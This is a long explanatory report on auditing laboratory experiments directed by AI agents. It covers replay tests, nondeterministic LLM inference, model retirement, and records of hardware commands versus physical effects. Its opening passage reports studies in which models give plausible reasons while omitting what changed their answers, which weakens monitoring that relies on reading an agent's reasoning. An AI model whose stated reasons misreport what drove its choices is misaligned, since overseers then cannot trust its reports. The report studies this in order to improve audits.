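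Other tests change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several, including inserting a mistake and replacing the text with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the original reasoning was probably unnecessary. Results vary by model and task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters. It also cites studies in which reasoning models did better than other models but were still far from perfect.

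These tests show that a model can give a plausible reason for its answer while leaving out something that changed the answer. This is also a problem for anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning, and a laboratory that sees only a provider's summary has even less information. The results do not give an error rate for laboratory agents, because the planted cues were artificial and several of the studies used standard test questions rather than experiments. A model that fails to mention a hint may also have been influenced by the reason it did give.

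In Experiment 17, an instruction in the system prompt to trust the optimizer might have been the real influence on the model's decision. The laboratory could test this by removing the information about untested conditions and asking the model again many times, since its answers can vary. If the model accepted the proposal just as often, the stated reason probably made little difference. The laboratory could then restore the information and remove the instruction instead. Both tests require the saved context, and neither would work on material inside an encrypted summary, which the laboratory cannot edit.

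According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, an agent's stated reason can support a claim about what drove its choice only if the record labels the claim as declared and someone validates it, through a rerun or an annotator's review. Even without validation, the stated reason is evidence of what the agent told the scientist before the experiment. If she read it and approved the experiment, it was part of the basis for her approval, even if something else drove the agent's choice.

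Parts of the agent's stated reason can also be checked. The table of earlier results would show whether anyone had tested conditions near 80 °C. If someone had, the scientist would have relied on a false statement and might want to review the agent's other decisions. The laboratory should therefore save the exact wording of the reason and the time it was given, label the reason "declared", and separately record any test of whether it influenced the decision.

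## Replaying a campaign directed by a language model

A laboratory that saved the AI agent's full context can test the decision in Experiment 17 even months later. "Replay" can mean several tests, and each supports a different conclusion.

### Four kinds of replay

| Test | What it needs | What agreement suggests | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback, which uses the stored model outputs without calling the model | Stored outputs and tool results, software versions, random-number state | The record and software are enough to retrace the campaign | Something in the record or software is missing or has changed |
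| Re-querying the same model | The stored context and settings, and access to the model | The choice was typical of that model with those inputs | Ordinary variation, an incomplete context or a changed model |
| Querying a different model | A context that the other model can read | The choice does not depend on one model | The models differ, and either could be right |
| Repeating the physical experiment | Materials, equipment and the delivered conditions | The result is repeatable | The reaction varies, or the recorded conditions are wrong |

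In playback of Experiment 17, the orchestrator receives the agent's stored acceptance and should produce the same instructions as before, 50 µL at 80 °C. If it produces anything else, the software or the record has changed. Playback can't show whether the model would accept the proposal again, because it doesn't run the model.

Re-querying the model tests whether it would accept the proposal again, but a single reply is weak evidence either way because the model's answers vary. Twenty replies are more informative. If the model accepts the proposal in 19 of them, the original acceptance was typical. If it accepts in only one, the original reply may have been rare, the stored context may be incomplete, or the provider may have changed the model.

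If a different model also accepts, the choice probably did not depend on a quirk of the first model, although two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Whether the second model accepts or rejects, its answer does not show why the first model accepted.

Repeating the reaction tests the 62% yield, but not the agent's decision to accept the proposal. The yield might come out near 62% every time, allowing for normal variation between runs, even if the agent accepted the proposal for a bad reason.

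### What playback can miss

Playback can fail even when every step is software. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and executed the stored code again without calling a model. A playback passed only if the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched the original, twice. With the settings declared for the original runs, 42 of the 71 passed. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed.

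Most of that gap came from harmless differences in the text of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only databases and test results, the counts were 66 and 70. The four remaining cases were more serious because the databases contained different data even though every printed output and test result matched.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested replay on a simulated task in which tools failed at random. The team saved snapshots of the task, restored each one five times, and continued with a fixed policy instead of a language model. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers.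 Saving that position too eliminated every difference.

Two playbacks of a campaign can agree and both be wrong, so a laboratory needs to compare the playback with the original record, not just with a second playback. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2014 method that compares the provenance of two runs and finds where they diverged, which is more useful than knowing only whether they differ.

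Playback of a laboratory campaign also has to take the instrument results from the archive, because calling a robot again would start a new experiment. By contrast, *Inquest* (2026), a tool for locating faulty code, can safely rerun its own tools because their results depend only on stored data and the query.

### Why the same input can give a different output

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. In practice, the same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the output should be the same every time.

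One reason is that computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of such sums for each token.

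Rounding alone would not make answers vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the changes in order to batch size. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up long sums. The laboratory's request can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier, even though the content of the other requests doesn't affect the calculation. An identical batch gives an identical result, because the calculations that produce a model's output usually avoid operations that depend on the order in which processors finish. An older explanation had attributed the variation to that unpredictable order.

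Expert routing further complicates replay in many large models. A small part of the model sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference could send the token to a different expert and change the result much more than the rounding alone would. Some software also limits how many tokens from a batch each expert can take, so other users' requests could affect which experts process a token. Both mechanisms are plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured the effect of routing separately.

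The provider can also change the model, the serving software or the hardware. Rounding differences vary with server load, but a provider's change may shift every later answer in the same direction.

### A measured case and its remedy

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

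The fix was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the sums, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model tested, Qwen3-235B, uses expert routing, so routing caused no variation of its own in this test once the order of addition was constant.

The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal.

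The serving program SGLang soon reduced the average slowdown from deterministic inference to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It also accepted a seed for each request, so answers could be repeated at temperatures above zero. At launch, its deterministic mode did not support models with expert routing.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, objected that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. In their test, a server handling 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 if one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way and then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last one that matched and continues from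 there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction, and the slowdown depends on how many requests need repeatable answers. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several newer schemes, including CoRun and BlockLock. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is now an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

These methods are available mainly to whoever runs the server. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of AI trading agents, ran its own model at temperature zero and got identical replies to identical prompts sent weeks apart more than 99.8% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced 34 of 34 calls on a server they controlled, but none of four on a hosted model with the same seed and a temperature of 1. Four calls is a tiny sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, which a customer would have no way to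 check.

### How small differences build up

Differences spread quickly within a reply because each new token depends on the ones before it. Gond and colleagues compared answers generated one at a time with answers to the same prompts from a busy server. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first mismatch, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

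A rounding difference is most likely to matter when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, the effect was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. At temperature zero, a rounding difference is most likely to change the output when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. An AI agent is therefore less likely to repeat its decision on a proposal when accepting and rejecting have similar probabilities than when it strongly favours one of them.

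Replies with different wording can lead to the same experiment. For example, two replies can give different reasons for accepting 50 µL at 80 °C and still lead to the same reaction. But the wording stays in the agent's context and can influence later choices.

Over a whole campaign, even rare mismatches add up. If 200 independent choices each match the original with a probability of 0.99, the chance that the whole path matches is

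0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. At 99.8% per choice, it is still only 67%. The choices don't have to be experiments. An agent that reads files, runs code and calls an optimizer may make 200 choices in a few dozen rounds.

The calculation still works even though real choices are not independent, as long as 0.99 is the chance that a choice matches given that all earlier ones matched. After the first mismatch, the agent is working from a different history, so comparing later choices one by one makes little sense. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test on the hosted model, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already left the original path. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared recorded sessions with two kinds of repeat. A replay that reused the stored tool results and forced the same tool choices scored 0.92 to 0.94 for similarity to the original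 sequence of calls, while fresh runs of the same tasks scored 0.68 to 0.70.

Re-querying each decision separately is therefore more informative. The laboratory gives the model the stored context for each decision and records its answer, using the stored context for the next decision regardless of that answer. With 200 choices and a 99% match rate, the laboratory would expect about two mismatches and could examine each one. Repeating these queries several times also provides a baseline for testing an agent's stated reason by removing information from its context.

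For open-ended choices, the laboratory also has to decide what counts as a match. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent planned the analysis of two quantum experiments 30 times each from the same document. The researchers scored the overlap between plans from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lists of candidate physical models scored 0.64 for one experiment and 0.84 for the other, and the analysis strategies scored 0.58 and 0.66. The newer Claude Fable 5 was not clearly more consistent, scoring 0.61 and 0.86 for candidate models and 0.66 and 0.68 for strategies. Some of the variation may have come from the literature search, because the agent found different papers in different runs.

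### When the model is no longer available

Re-querying is possible only while somebody still runs the model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. The models it retired in 2026 were between one and just over two years old, counting from the dates in their names. If a chemist's paper spends a year in review, the model that directed the experiments could easily be retired by the end of it.

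The date can also depend on where the laboratory gets the model. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own schedules for Anthropic's models. GitHub (2026) announced in July that most users of its Copilot assistant would lose Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1 September, although Anthropic plans to keep that model until at least 17 February 2027.

A model can also change without being retired if the laboratory used an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) describes a simulated market whose agents used DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat`. The provider's replies did not identify the version behind the name, so a later run might use a different model. The researchers published every prompt and response, so others can play back and inspect the run but cannot reliably re-query the model. Using a fixed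 version avoids this problem until that version is retired, although the provider's hardware and serving software can still change.

Providers can also remove settings that a replay depends on. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, and requests to that version that include it return an error. Its newer models also reject any non-default temperature sent through older versions. A laboratory that ran an experiment at temperature zero before the change may need both the old API version and the old model to repeat the request.

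Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again but has set no date. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models limits research. Preserving the weights makes it possible to re-query a retired model in the future, but it doesn't let an auditor do so today.

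A laboratory that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy, which no provider can retire or replace, and can run it with batch-invariant kernels. It also has to keep the serving software and suitable hardware, because a different graphics processor or software version can change the arithmetic, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. The laboratory has to pay to run the server and can choose only models whose developers release the weights. It could also use a hosted model for open-ended planning and an open-weight model for routine decisions that someone may want to audit.

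### A microscopy campaign with two kinds of choice

Another way to limit the problem is to let the language model make fewer of the choices. Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues did this in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, published in September 2026. They studied a ceramic containing small regions, called domains, whose electric polarization can reverse under a voltage. Their method, piezoresponse force microscopy, applies a voltage through a fine tip and measures how the material moves in response. The system's only instruction was to determine how the local domain structure affects this reversal of polarization.

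The system began by scanning a square 15 micrometres wide. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero, then wrote code that turned the scan into three maps, scoring each pixel for its polarization state, its closeness to a domain wall and the variation around it. A fourth map marked scratches and other places where a measurement might be unreliable. About 76% of the pixels remained usable.

For each measurement, the model chose one of the three maps and whether to seek the highest score, the lowest score or something different from earlier points. An ordinary algorithm always chose the location by combining the chosen map with the reliability map, applying a penalty near points already measured, and selecting the pixel with the highest result. The model planned the voltage in a separate step.

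| Decision | Model's choice | Algorithm's pixel | Peak voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest polarization score | (34, 72) | 3.5 V |
| 2 | Closest to a domain wall | (239, 73) | 4.0 V |
| 3 | Lowest polarization score | (79, 163) | 4.5 V |
| 4 | Farthest from a domain wall | (11, 237) | 4.5 V |
| 14 | Stop | None | None |

The model raised the voltage twice because the first two responses had not fully saturated, then kept it at 4.5 V so that later measurements would be comparable. It made 13 measurements over 14 decisions, the last of which was to stop, well before the limit of 25. It had returned three times to low-polarization areas, looking for one that was also far from a wall. The team later confirmed that the usable part of the scan contained no such area.

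Slautin and colleagues then reimplemented the point-selection algorithm and ran it on the stored maps. It returned the exact recorded pixel for 11 of the 13 measurements. The paper does not explain the other two, and the only clue is a figure showing how many pixels tied for the highest score at each measurement. If several pixels had tied, the two versions of the algorithm could have picked different ones, just as the order of a candidate list can settle a tie in Bayesian optimization. But the paper does not connect the ties to the two mismatches, and a small difference between the two programs could also explain them. The stored maps and code are public, so readers could investigate the cause.

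The team also repeated some of the model's work. In one test, the model reviewed seven measured responses ten times each. An ordinary program calculated the numbers it received, so they were identical each time it reviewed the same response. The model gave each response the same quality label all ten times, and its stated confidence varied by no more than 0.10 for any one response.

The maps were much less repeatable. The team ran the image analysis four times on another scan of the same kind of ceramic. Every run mapped closeness to domain walls, but the average correlation between two runs' maps was only 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. The combined score from all the maps in a run had an average correlation of 0.02 between runs, or essentially none. The runs were consistent about which damaged areas to avoid.

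Even with this separation, a new run of the model would probably produce a different map and send the tip somewhere else, although the algorithm should always pick the same pixel from a given map. Slautin and colleagues argue that repeatability should also be judged by whether the runs find the same physical concepts. That is reasonable for a conclusion about domain walls in general, but someone trying to reproduce a particular measurement needs the original map.

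The paper does not report repeating the 14 decisions themselves. The archive makes this possible because it contains the text summary that the model received before each decision, along with its choice and stated reasons. Repeating them would also be cheap, but Anthropic already classes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a legacy model and guarantees its availability only until February 2027.

### When a replay asks for a measurement nobody made

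Researchers can answer a new question from archived data only if the archive contains the necessary measurement. Slautin and colleagues kept the model's recorded choices and reran the algorithm without the reliability map. This moved 10 of the 13 points, 6 of them to pixels that the map had marked as less reliable. The map therefore affected which points the algorithm chose, but the rerun can't show what the microscope would have measured at the new points, because the tip never went there.

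The microscope measured the switching response at only 13 of the scan's approximately 50,000 usable pixels. According to the summary the model received before its last decision, 98% of the usable area was more than five pixels from any measured point. The count of ten comes from checking each choice separately, but in a real campaign without the map, the first relocated measurement might have led the model to make a different second decision, and the recorded choices would no longer apply.

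Slautin and colleagues suggest using archived campaigns to compare AI systems without running the microscope again. Researchers can use an archive to test whether another model would give a stored response the same quality label, or what it would choose next at a given point. They can find out which system would have run the better campaign only if the archive contains a result for every option. Liu and colleagues could simulate whole campaigns with different injection limits because they had stored measurements for all the wells on their plate.

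When a replay needs a measurement that is missing from the original record, the laboratory can stop and record where the replay diverged from the original campaign, run the new experiment, or use a predicted value. A prediction lets the replay continue, but every later choice then depends partly on a result that was never measured. The laboratory should label predicted values clearly and check whether a different plausible prediction would change the outcome. A new experiment gives real evidence, though the sample or the microscope tip may have changed since the original campaign.

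In Experiment 17, this problem arises even if the AI agent makes the same choice again. Suppose it accepts 50 µL at 80 °C in every re-query. A simple replay program would look up Experiment 17 and return a yield of 62%, but the robot got that yield with 44 µL at 76 °C. The archive contains no result for the reaction the agent chose.

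## What the hardware was told to do and what it did

Between the AI agent's acceptance and the finished reaction, the volume changed from 50 µL to 44 µL and the temperature from 80 °C to 76 °C. To find out where each change occurred, an investigator needs five separate records: the requested action, the command sent, the device's acknowledgement, its sensor reading, and independent evidence of the physical effect. Laboratory software can easily reduce all five to a single line, such as "dispensed 50 µL, OK".

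### Five records of one action

| Record | Catalyst | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | 50 µL of stock | 80 °C |
| Command sent | Move the plunger the distance calibrated as 50 µL | Set the heater to 80 °C |
| Acknowledgement | "Done" | "Setpoint accepted" |
| Sensor reading | Plunger travel equivalent to 50 µL | 76 °C |
| Independent evidence | Balance reading equivalent to 44 µL | 76 °C on a separate probe in the vial |

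The heater's own sensor shows that it fell 4 °C short, but the pipette's records all agree with 50 µL. Only the balance shows that 6 µL is missing, so a laboratory without one would have recorded 50 µL without knowing of the error.

The first mismatch also suggests where to look for the fault. If the command differs from the request, the problem is probably in the software or a calibration file. If the sensor reading differs from the command, the device may have a weak heater or a stalled motor. If only the independent evidence differs, as with the catalyst, the cause is something the sensor cannot detect, such as an air bubble or a leaking tip.

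An AI agent's request can be very different from the command the instrument receives. In the microscopy campaign described in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, the agent could ask for a wider voltage range but could not send unbounded commands to the hardware.

A robot can also carry out every command correctly and still ruin an experiment. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks code for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot, for mistakes such as reusing a tip in a way that contaminates a control sample. The system was tested on 24 protocols, 11 of which were supposed to be correct. Two of those 11 contained a real tip-reuse mistake, which the robot's log would not show as an error.

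Acknowledgements are the easiest of the five to misread. Bluesky, open-source software that controls experiments at several synchrotrons (large X-ray sources), tracks a slow action with a status object. The status ends in success, an error or a timeout, whichever comes first (Porzio, 2024, *Bluesky Training*). But "success" depends on the device's rule. A heater might report success when it receives the setpoint, when it first comes within 5 °C, or when it has held the temperature for a minute. Under the second rule, 76 °C counts as success, so the laboratory should store the rule with the acknowledgement.

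### What the optimizer learns from the wrong numbers

Suppose two earlier reactions in the campaign ran exactly as planned at 76 °C, one with 40 µL of catalyst and one with 48 µL. The optimizer can receive the result of Experiment 17 with either the commanded conditions or the measured ones:

| Reaction | Commanded | Measured | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reaction | 40 µL, 76 °C | 40 µL, 76 °C | 58% |
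| Earlier reaction | 48 µL, 76 °C | 48 µL, 76 °C | 60% |
| Experiment 17 | 50 µL, 80 °C | 44 µL, 76 °C | 62% |

The measured values show that all three reactions ran at the same temperature and that the middle volume gave the highest yield. A parabola through those three points peaks at about 45 µL and falls to 42% at 55 µL. Three points are too few to trust the curve that far out, but they give no reason to add more catalyst. An optimizer given the commanded values might still try 55 µL at 84 °C next, because in those values the yield seems to rise with more catalyst and more heat.

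The mistake can also make the experiment look noisier than it is. Suppose the robot later delivers exactly 50 µL at 80 °C and the yield is 57%. The optimizer now has two results, 62% and 57%, under apparently identical conditions, so it can attribute the difference only to measurement noise, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If it had previously assumed 2 points, the expected information from measuring a reaction with an uncertainty of 8 points falls from 2.0 bits to 1.3. The optimizer may then run unnecessary repeats.

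A constant error does less damage within a campaign. If the pipette always delivers 12% too little, the optimizer can still find the best command for that pipette. Recalibrating it causes a problem, because "50 µL" then means 44 µL in the old results and 50 µL in the new ones.

A laboratory can fix this by giving the optimizer the best available estimate of the actual conditions, along with its uncertainty, and keeping the commanded values in the record. It should not overwrite 50 with 44, because the auditor needs the original number to explain the optimizer's choice.

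### Setpoints, readbacks and shared identifiers

Bluesky is a good example of how to keep these values separate but linked. It began at the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II) in New York, and according to *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025), facilities in Britain, Canada and Australia now contribute to it. The software automatically records details such as motor positions.

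Bluesky stores a run as a series of linked documents. NSLS-II's *Data Model* describes a start document for everything known beforehand, events for the measurements, descriptors that explain the measurements, and a stop document for the outcome. NSLS-II's *Bluesky Event Model Documentation* puts the intended experiment in the start document. An event for the heater in Experiment 17 could look like this, with times in seconds from the start of heating:

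```
{'data':       {'heater_setpoint': 80.0, 'heater_readback': 76.0},
 'timestamps': {'heater_setpoint': 0.0,  'heater_readback': 600.4},
 'time': 600.5, 'seq_num': 1,
 'uid': 'event17', 'descriptor': 'heater17'}
```

NSLS-II's *Event Descriptors* gives a real example in which a motor was told to move to 3.0 mm (the setpoint) and its measured position was 3.05 mm (the readback). Each value has its own timestamp, and a temperature in the same event is timestamped 0.42 seconds after the motor position. The descriptor adds the units, the hardware source, and settings that rarely change, such as the motor's offset of 0.1 mm. Bluesky reads those settings the first time it reads the device in a run, so a recalibration halfway through could be missing from the record unless the software records it separately.

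Every document has a unique identifier, and the links lead back to the start document. An auditor can therefore trace the 76 °C back to the intended 80 °C without matching file names or times. The stop document contains an exit status, but this could be "success" for Experiment 17 because the plan ran to the end. As with ProvONE, the laboratory still needs its own rule to compare the two temperatures.

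Identifiers help only if the software fills them in. In WEI, a package for laboratory automation, the event that starts a campaign has fields for the experiment and campaign identifiers, but the experiment identifier is empty by default. A heater reading without an experiment identifier could belong to Experiment 16 or 17, and the auditor would have to rely on timestamps to tell which.

### Aligning the clocks

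Setty and colleagues found that the clocks of their robot and the computer monitoring it typically differed by about 25 seconds. If a heater is warming at 10 °C per minute, that difference, if uncorrected, could make its temperature appear wrong by about 4 °C, which is as large as the shortfall in Experiment 17.

One way to measure the offset is for the computer to ask the robot for the time and assume that the robot answered halfway between the question and the reply:

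offset = robot's time − (time sent + time received) / 2

If the computer sends the request at 100.0 seconds, the robot's clock reads 125.1 when it answers, and the computer receives the reply at 100.2, the estimated offset is 25.0 seconds. The estimate can be wrong by at most half the round trip, or 0.1 seconds.

Setty and colleagues' software read the robot's time from the date in its web replies at the start of each run and used it to correct the timestamp of every command. They checked that each command matched the right camera image to within one frame, or one second. That was accurate enough for their purpose, but a single correction at the start cannot account for clock drift during a campaign of several days. The laboratory should measure the offset regularly and keep the original timestamps, so that someone can redo the correction if it proves wrong.

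### Checking the physical effect

A device's error codes are useful, but they cover only the faults it can detect. The OT-2 has no sensor that measures how much liquid it draws up or dispenses. It could deliver 44 µL instead of 50 µL without reporting an error, so a log with no errors is not evidence that the volume was right.

More expensive robots measure the pressure inside the pipette. Setty and colleagues describe a system from the manufacturer Hamilton that records a pressure curve for every pipetting channel and compares it with the expected range for that type of liquid. A blocked tip or an air bubble can change the shape of the curve. Tecan, another manufacturer, combines pressure with electrical detection of the liquid's surface. Robots with these features cost about $100,000 to $300,000. The laboratory should save the whole curve, because a stored "pass" would be hard to re-examine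 if someone later decided the expected range was too wide.

Weighing is more direct. If the catalyst stock has a density of 0.9 g/mL, 50 µL weighs 45.0 mg and 44 µL weighs 39.6 mg, a difference that a good laboratory balance can easily detect. But the balance measures mass, so the record must also include the density. If someone entered 0.8 g/mL by mistake, the software would convert 39.6 mg to 49.5 µL, and the shortfall would go unnoticed. Evaporation can also cause errors, since losing 1 mg of this liquid would look like a 1.1 µL shortfall.

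Cameras are cheap and can monitor a robot that has no sensors of its own. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes using a webcam to check whether people had put the right plates, tip racks and other equipment in the right places before a run. On a correctly prepared deck, 95.1% of 348 classifications matched the protocol. Fifteen of the 17 errors came from confusing two similar aluminium blocks.

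That figure does not show how often the system catches real mistakes, because the deck in the test was correct. The system also cannot stop the robot, so a person has to notice the warning. In Experiment 17 it might detect the wrong tip rack, but not a missing 6 µL, because it does not measure volumes or monitor pipetting.

Setty and colleagues did monitor pipetting, using software that takes four images of the tip as the robot fills and empties it and compares them with images of normal transfers. In an offline test, the software caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. If those rates held on a 96-well plate with two real failures, it would flag about 56 of the 94 good wells and probably one of the two bad ones. Ten normal wells are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, but the result explains why the team has a vision-language model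 review flagged wells before the system pauses the robot.

They then ran the complete system live, five times for each condition:

| Planted failure | Caught when the model reviewed flagged wells | Caught when the model reviewed every well |
|---|---|---|
| Some red dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some yellow dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some water left in the tip | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
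| No red dye drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

Reviewing every well would cost an estimated $10.33 per plate instead of $1.63, and it did not help in every case. After dispensing, a tip that was never filled looks the same as one that emptied normally.

The shortfall in Experiment 17 would be harder to detect than most of these. In the offline test, the software caught all three cases in which 75% of the liquid stayed in the tip, but only one of three in which 25% did. Experiment 17 was only 12% short. If the robot had drawn up only 44 µL, the tip would have emptied normally and left nothing to see. The software also uses the first wells of each run as its baseline for normal operation, so it could miss a fault that was present from the start.

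A detection system also has to record what it found. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark for robot failures in simulated chemistry laboratories, tests whether AI models can locate a failure, classify it, judge its severity and plan a correction. Those details matter because chemical steps are often irreversible. Retrying might be safe if the robot dropped an empty pipette tip but dangerous if it has already added half the catalyst.

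Reference samples test the measurement rather than the robot. In Luthra and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the scientist gave the AI agents a nominal distance between the sample and the detector. A scan of silver behenate, a compound whose X-ray pattern is well known, showed that the distance was inaccurate. For Experiment 17, the laboratory could run a sample of known composition through the analyser just before or after `vial17`. If the analyser gave the wrong value for the known sample, the 62% would need correction too.

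### A confirmed setting that had no effect

In another of Luthra and colleagues' X-ray sessions, software chose where on a sample to measure next. The configured minimum step was 0.01 mm, and the AI agent leading the team confirmed the setting, but the measurements stayed on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist noticed the pattern in a live plot, and the agent responsible for choosing positions then corrected the code.

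The fault was in the software that selected the positions, so comparing each motor's setpoint with its readback might not have revealed it. If the software commanded 1.25 mm and the motor moved to 1.25 mm, the two values matched. Confirming the setting did not help either, because the configured value really was 0.01 mm. Someone had to compare the setting with its effect across several measurements.

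A program could have made this comparison. On a 0.01 mm grid, only one position in five along each axis is also on the 0.05 mm grid. If the software were using the finer grid and had no preference for particular positions, the chance of five in a row landing on the coarser one would be

(1/5)<sup>5</sup> = 1/3,125

A rule that raised an alert after five such positions would produce few false alarms. But somebody has to think of the rule, and the laboratory's next problem might be one that nobody anticipated. The plot was useful because it let the scientist notice a pattern she wasn't looking for.

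### When the records agree and are wrong

A miscalibrated sensor can make a wrong temperature look correct. Suppose the heater's sensor reads 4 °C too high. The controller keeps heating until the sensor reads 80 °C, but the vial is then at only 76 °C. The request, command, acknowledgement and readback all agree, but their agreement is weak evidence of the vial's temperature because the controller used the faulty sensor to produce it.

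A second probe would expose the error, unless someone had calibrated both probes against the same faulty thermometer. A laboratory could also heat a sealed vial of naphthalene, which melts at about 80 °C. If the naphthalene stays solid while the heater reads 82 °C, the sensor is probably reading too high. Each check should go into the record with its date. If the heater passed on the 1st of the month and failed on the 15th, every run in between is suspect, because the record does not show when the error began.

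Unreported manual interventions cause a different problem. Suppose a chemist sees that the vial looks low and adds 6 µL of catalyst with a hand pipette. The robot's log and the balance reading of 44 µL are both accurate, but the reaction now contains 50 µL, so replacing the commanded volume with the measured one would make the record worse.

Weighing the vial again just before heating would show an extra 5.4 mg that cannot be explained by any command. A door sensor or a camera could provide similar evidence. These checks may not show who intervened or why, so the laboratory should also make it easy to record an intervention. Opening the door could bring up a short form with choices such as "added liquid", "moved vial" and "looked only".

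Retries are hard to detect when the device handles them internally. A pipette might fail to draw up liquid, try again, and send a single "done" message. The record then contains one action instead of two. One clue is a longer step, such as one that normally takes four seconds but took nine. A pressure curve could also show both attempts. The laboratory can ask the manufacturer whether the device can report each attempt or turn off automatic retries.

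The orchestrator can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot delivers 44 µL but its reply gets lost, so the command times out. If the orchestrator sends the command again, the vial ends up with 88 µL. A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time, so the orchestrator should check the vial before retrying. It also helps to give every command a unique identifier that stays the same on a retry. A robot that keeps a list of completed commands can then recognise the repeat and return the earlier result without dispensing again.

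### Flight recorders for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state so that investigators could work out how and why an accident happened. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robot Accident Investigation* that without such a recorder, people may have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong.

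The idea led to RoboTIPS, a research project focused on social robots, which work close to people. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes recorders the project built and tested, including some for two small robots, e-puck and MIRO. The team presented its draft standard to robotics experts and policymakers at a UK parliamentary group's roundtable, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*.

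The draft, in Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, separates several things that ordinary logs combine:

| Field | What it stores | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `actD` | The value a motor or other actuator was told to reach | No |
| `actV` | The value it reached | No |
| `botT` | The time on the robot's clock | Yes |
| `decC` | A code for the robot's decision, and the reason | No |

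The recorder also stamps each record with its own time, so an investigator can compare the two clocks. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. But the commanded and actual motor positions are both optional fields, so a recorder could comply with the draft without storing either for any motor.

Even a full set of fields would not have solved the problem in Experiment 17. If `actV` came from the plunger's position, the recorder would store 50 µL as both the demand and the actual value. The draft lets manufacturers define extra fields, so a laboratory could add the balance reading. The laboratory would also have to copy the records elsewhere, because a full recorder overwrites its oldest data. Overwriting suits an investigation that starts soon after a crash, but questions about an experiment may come up a year later.

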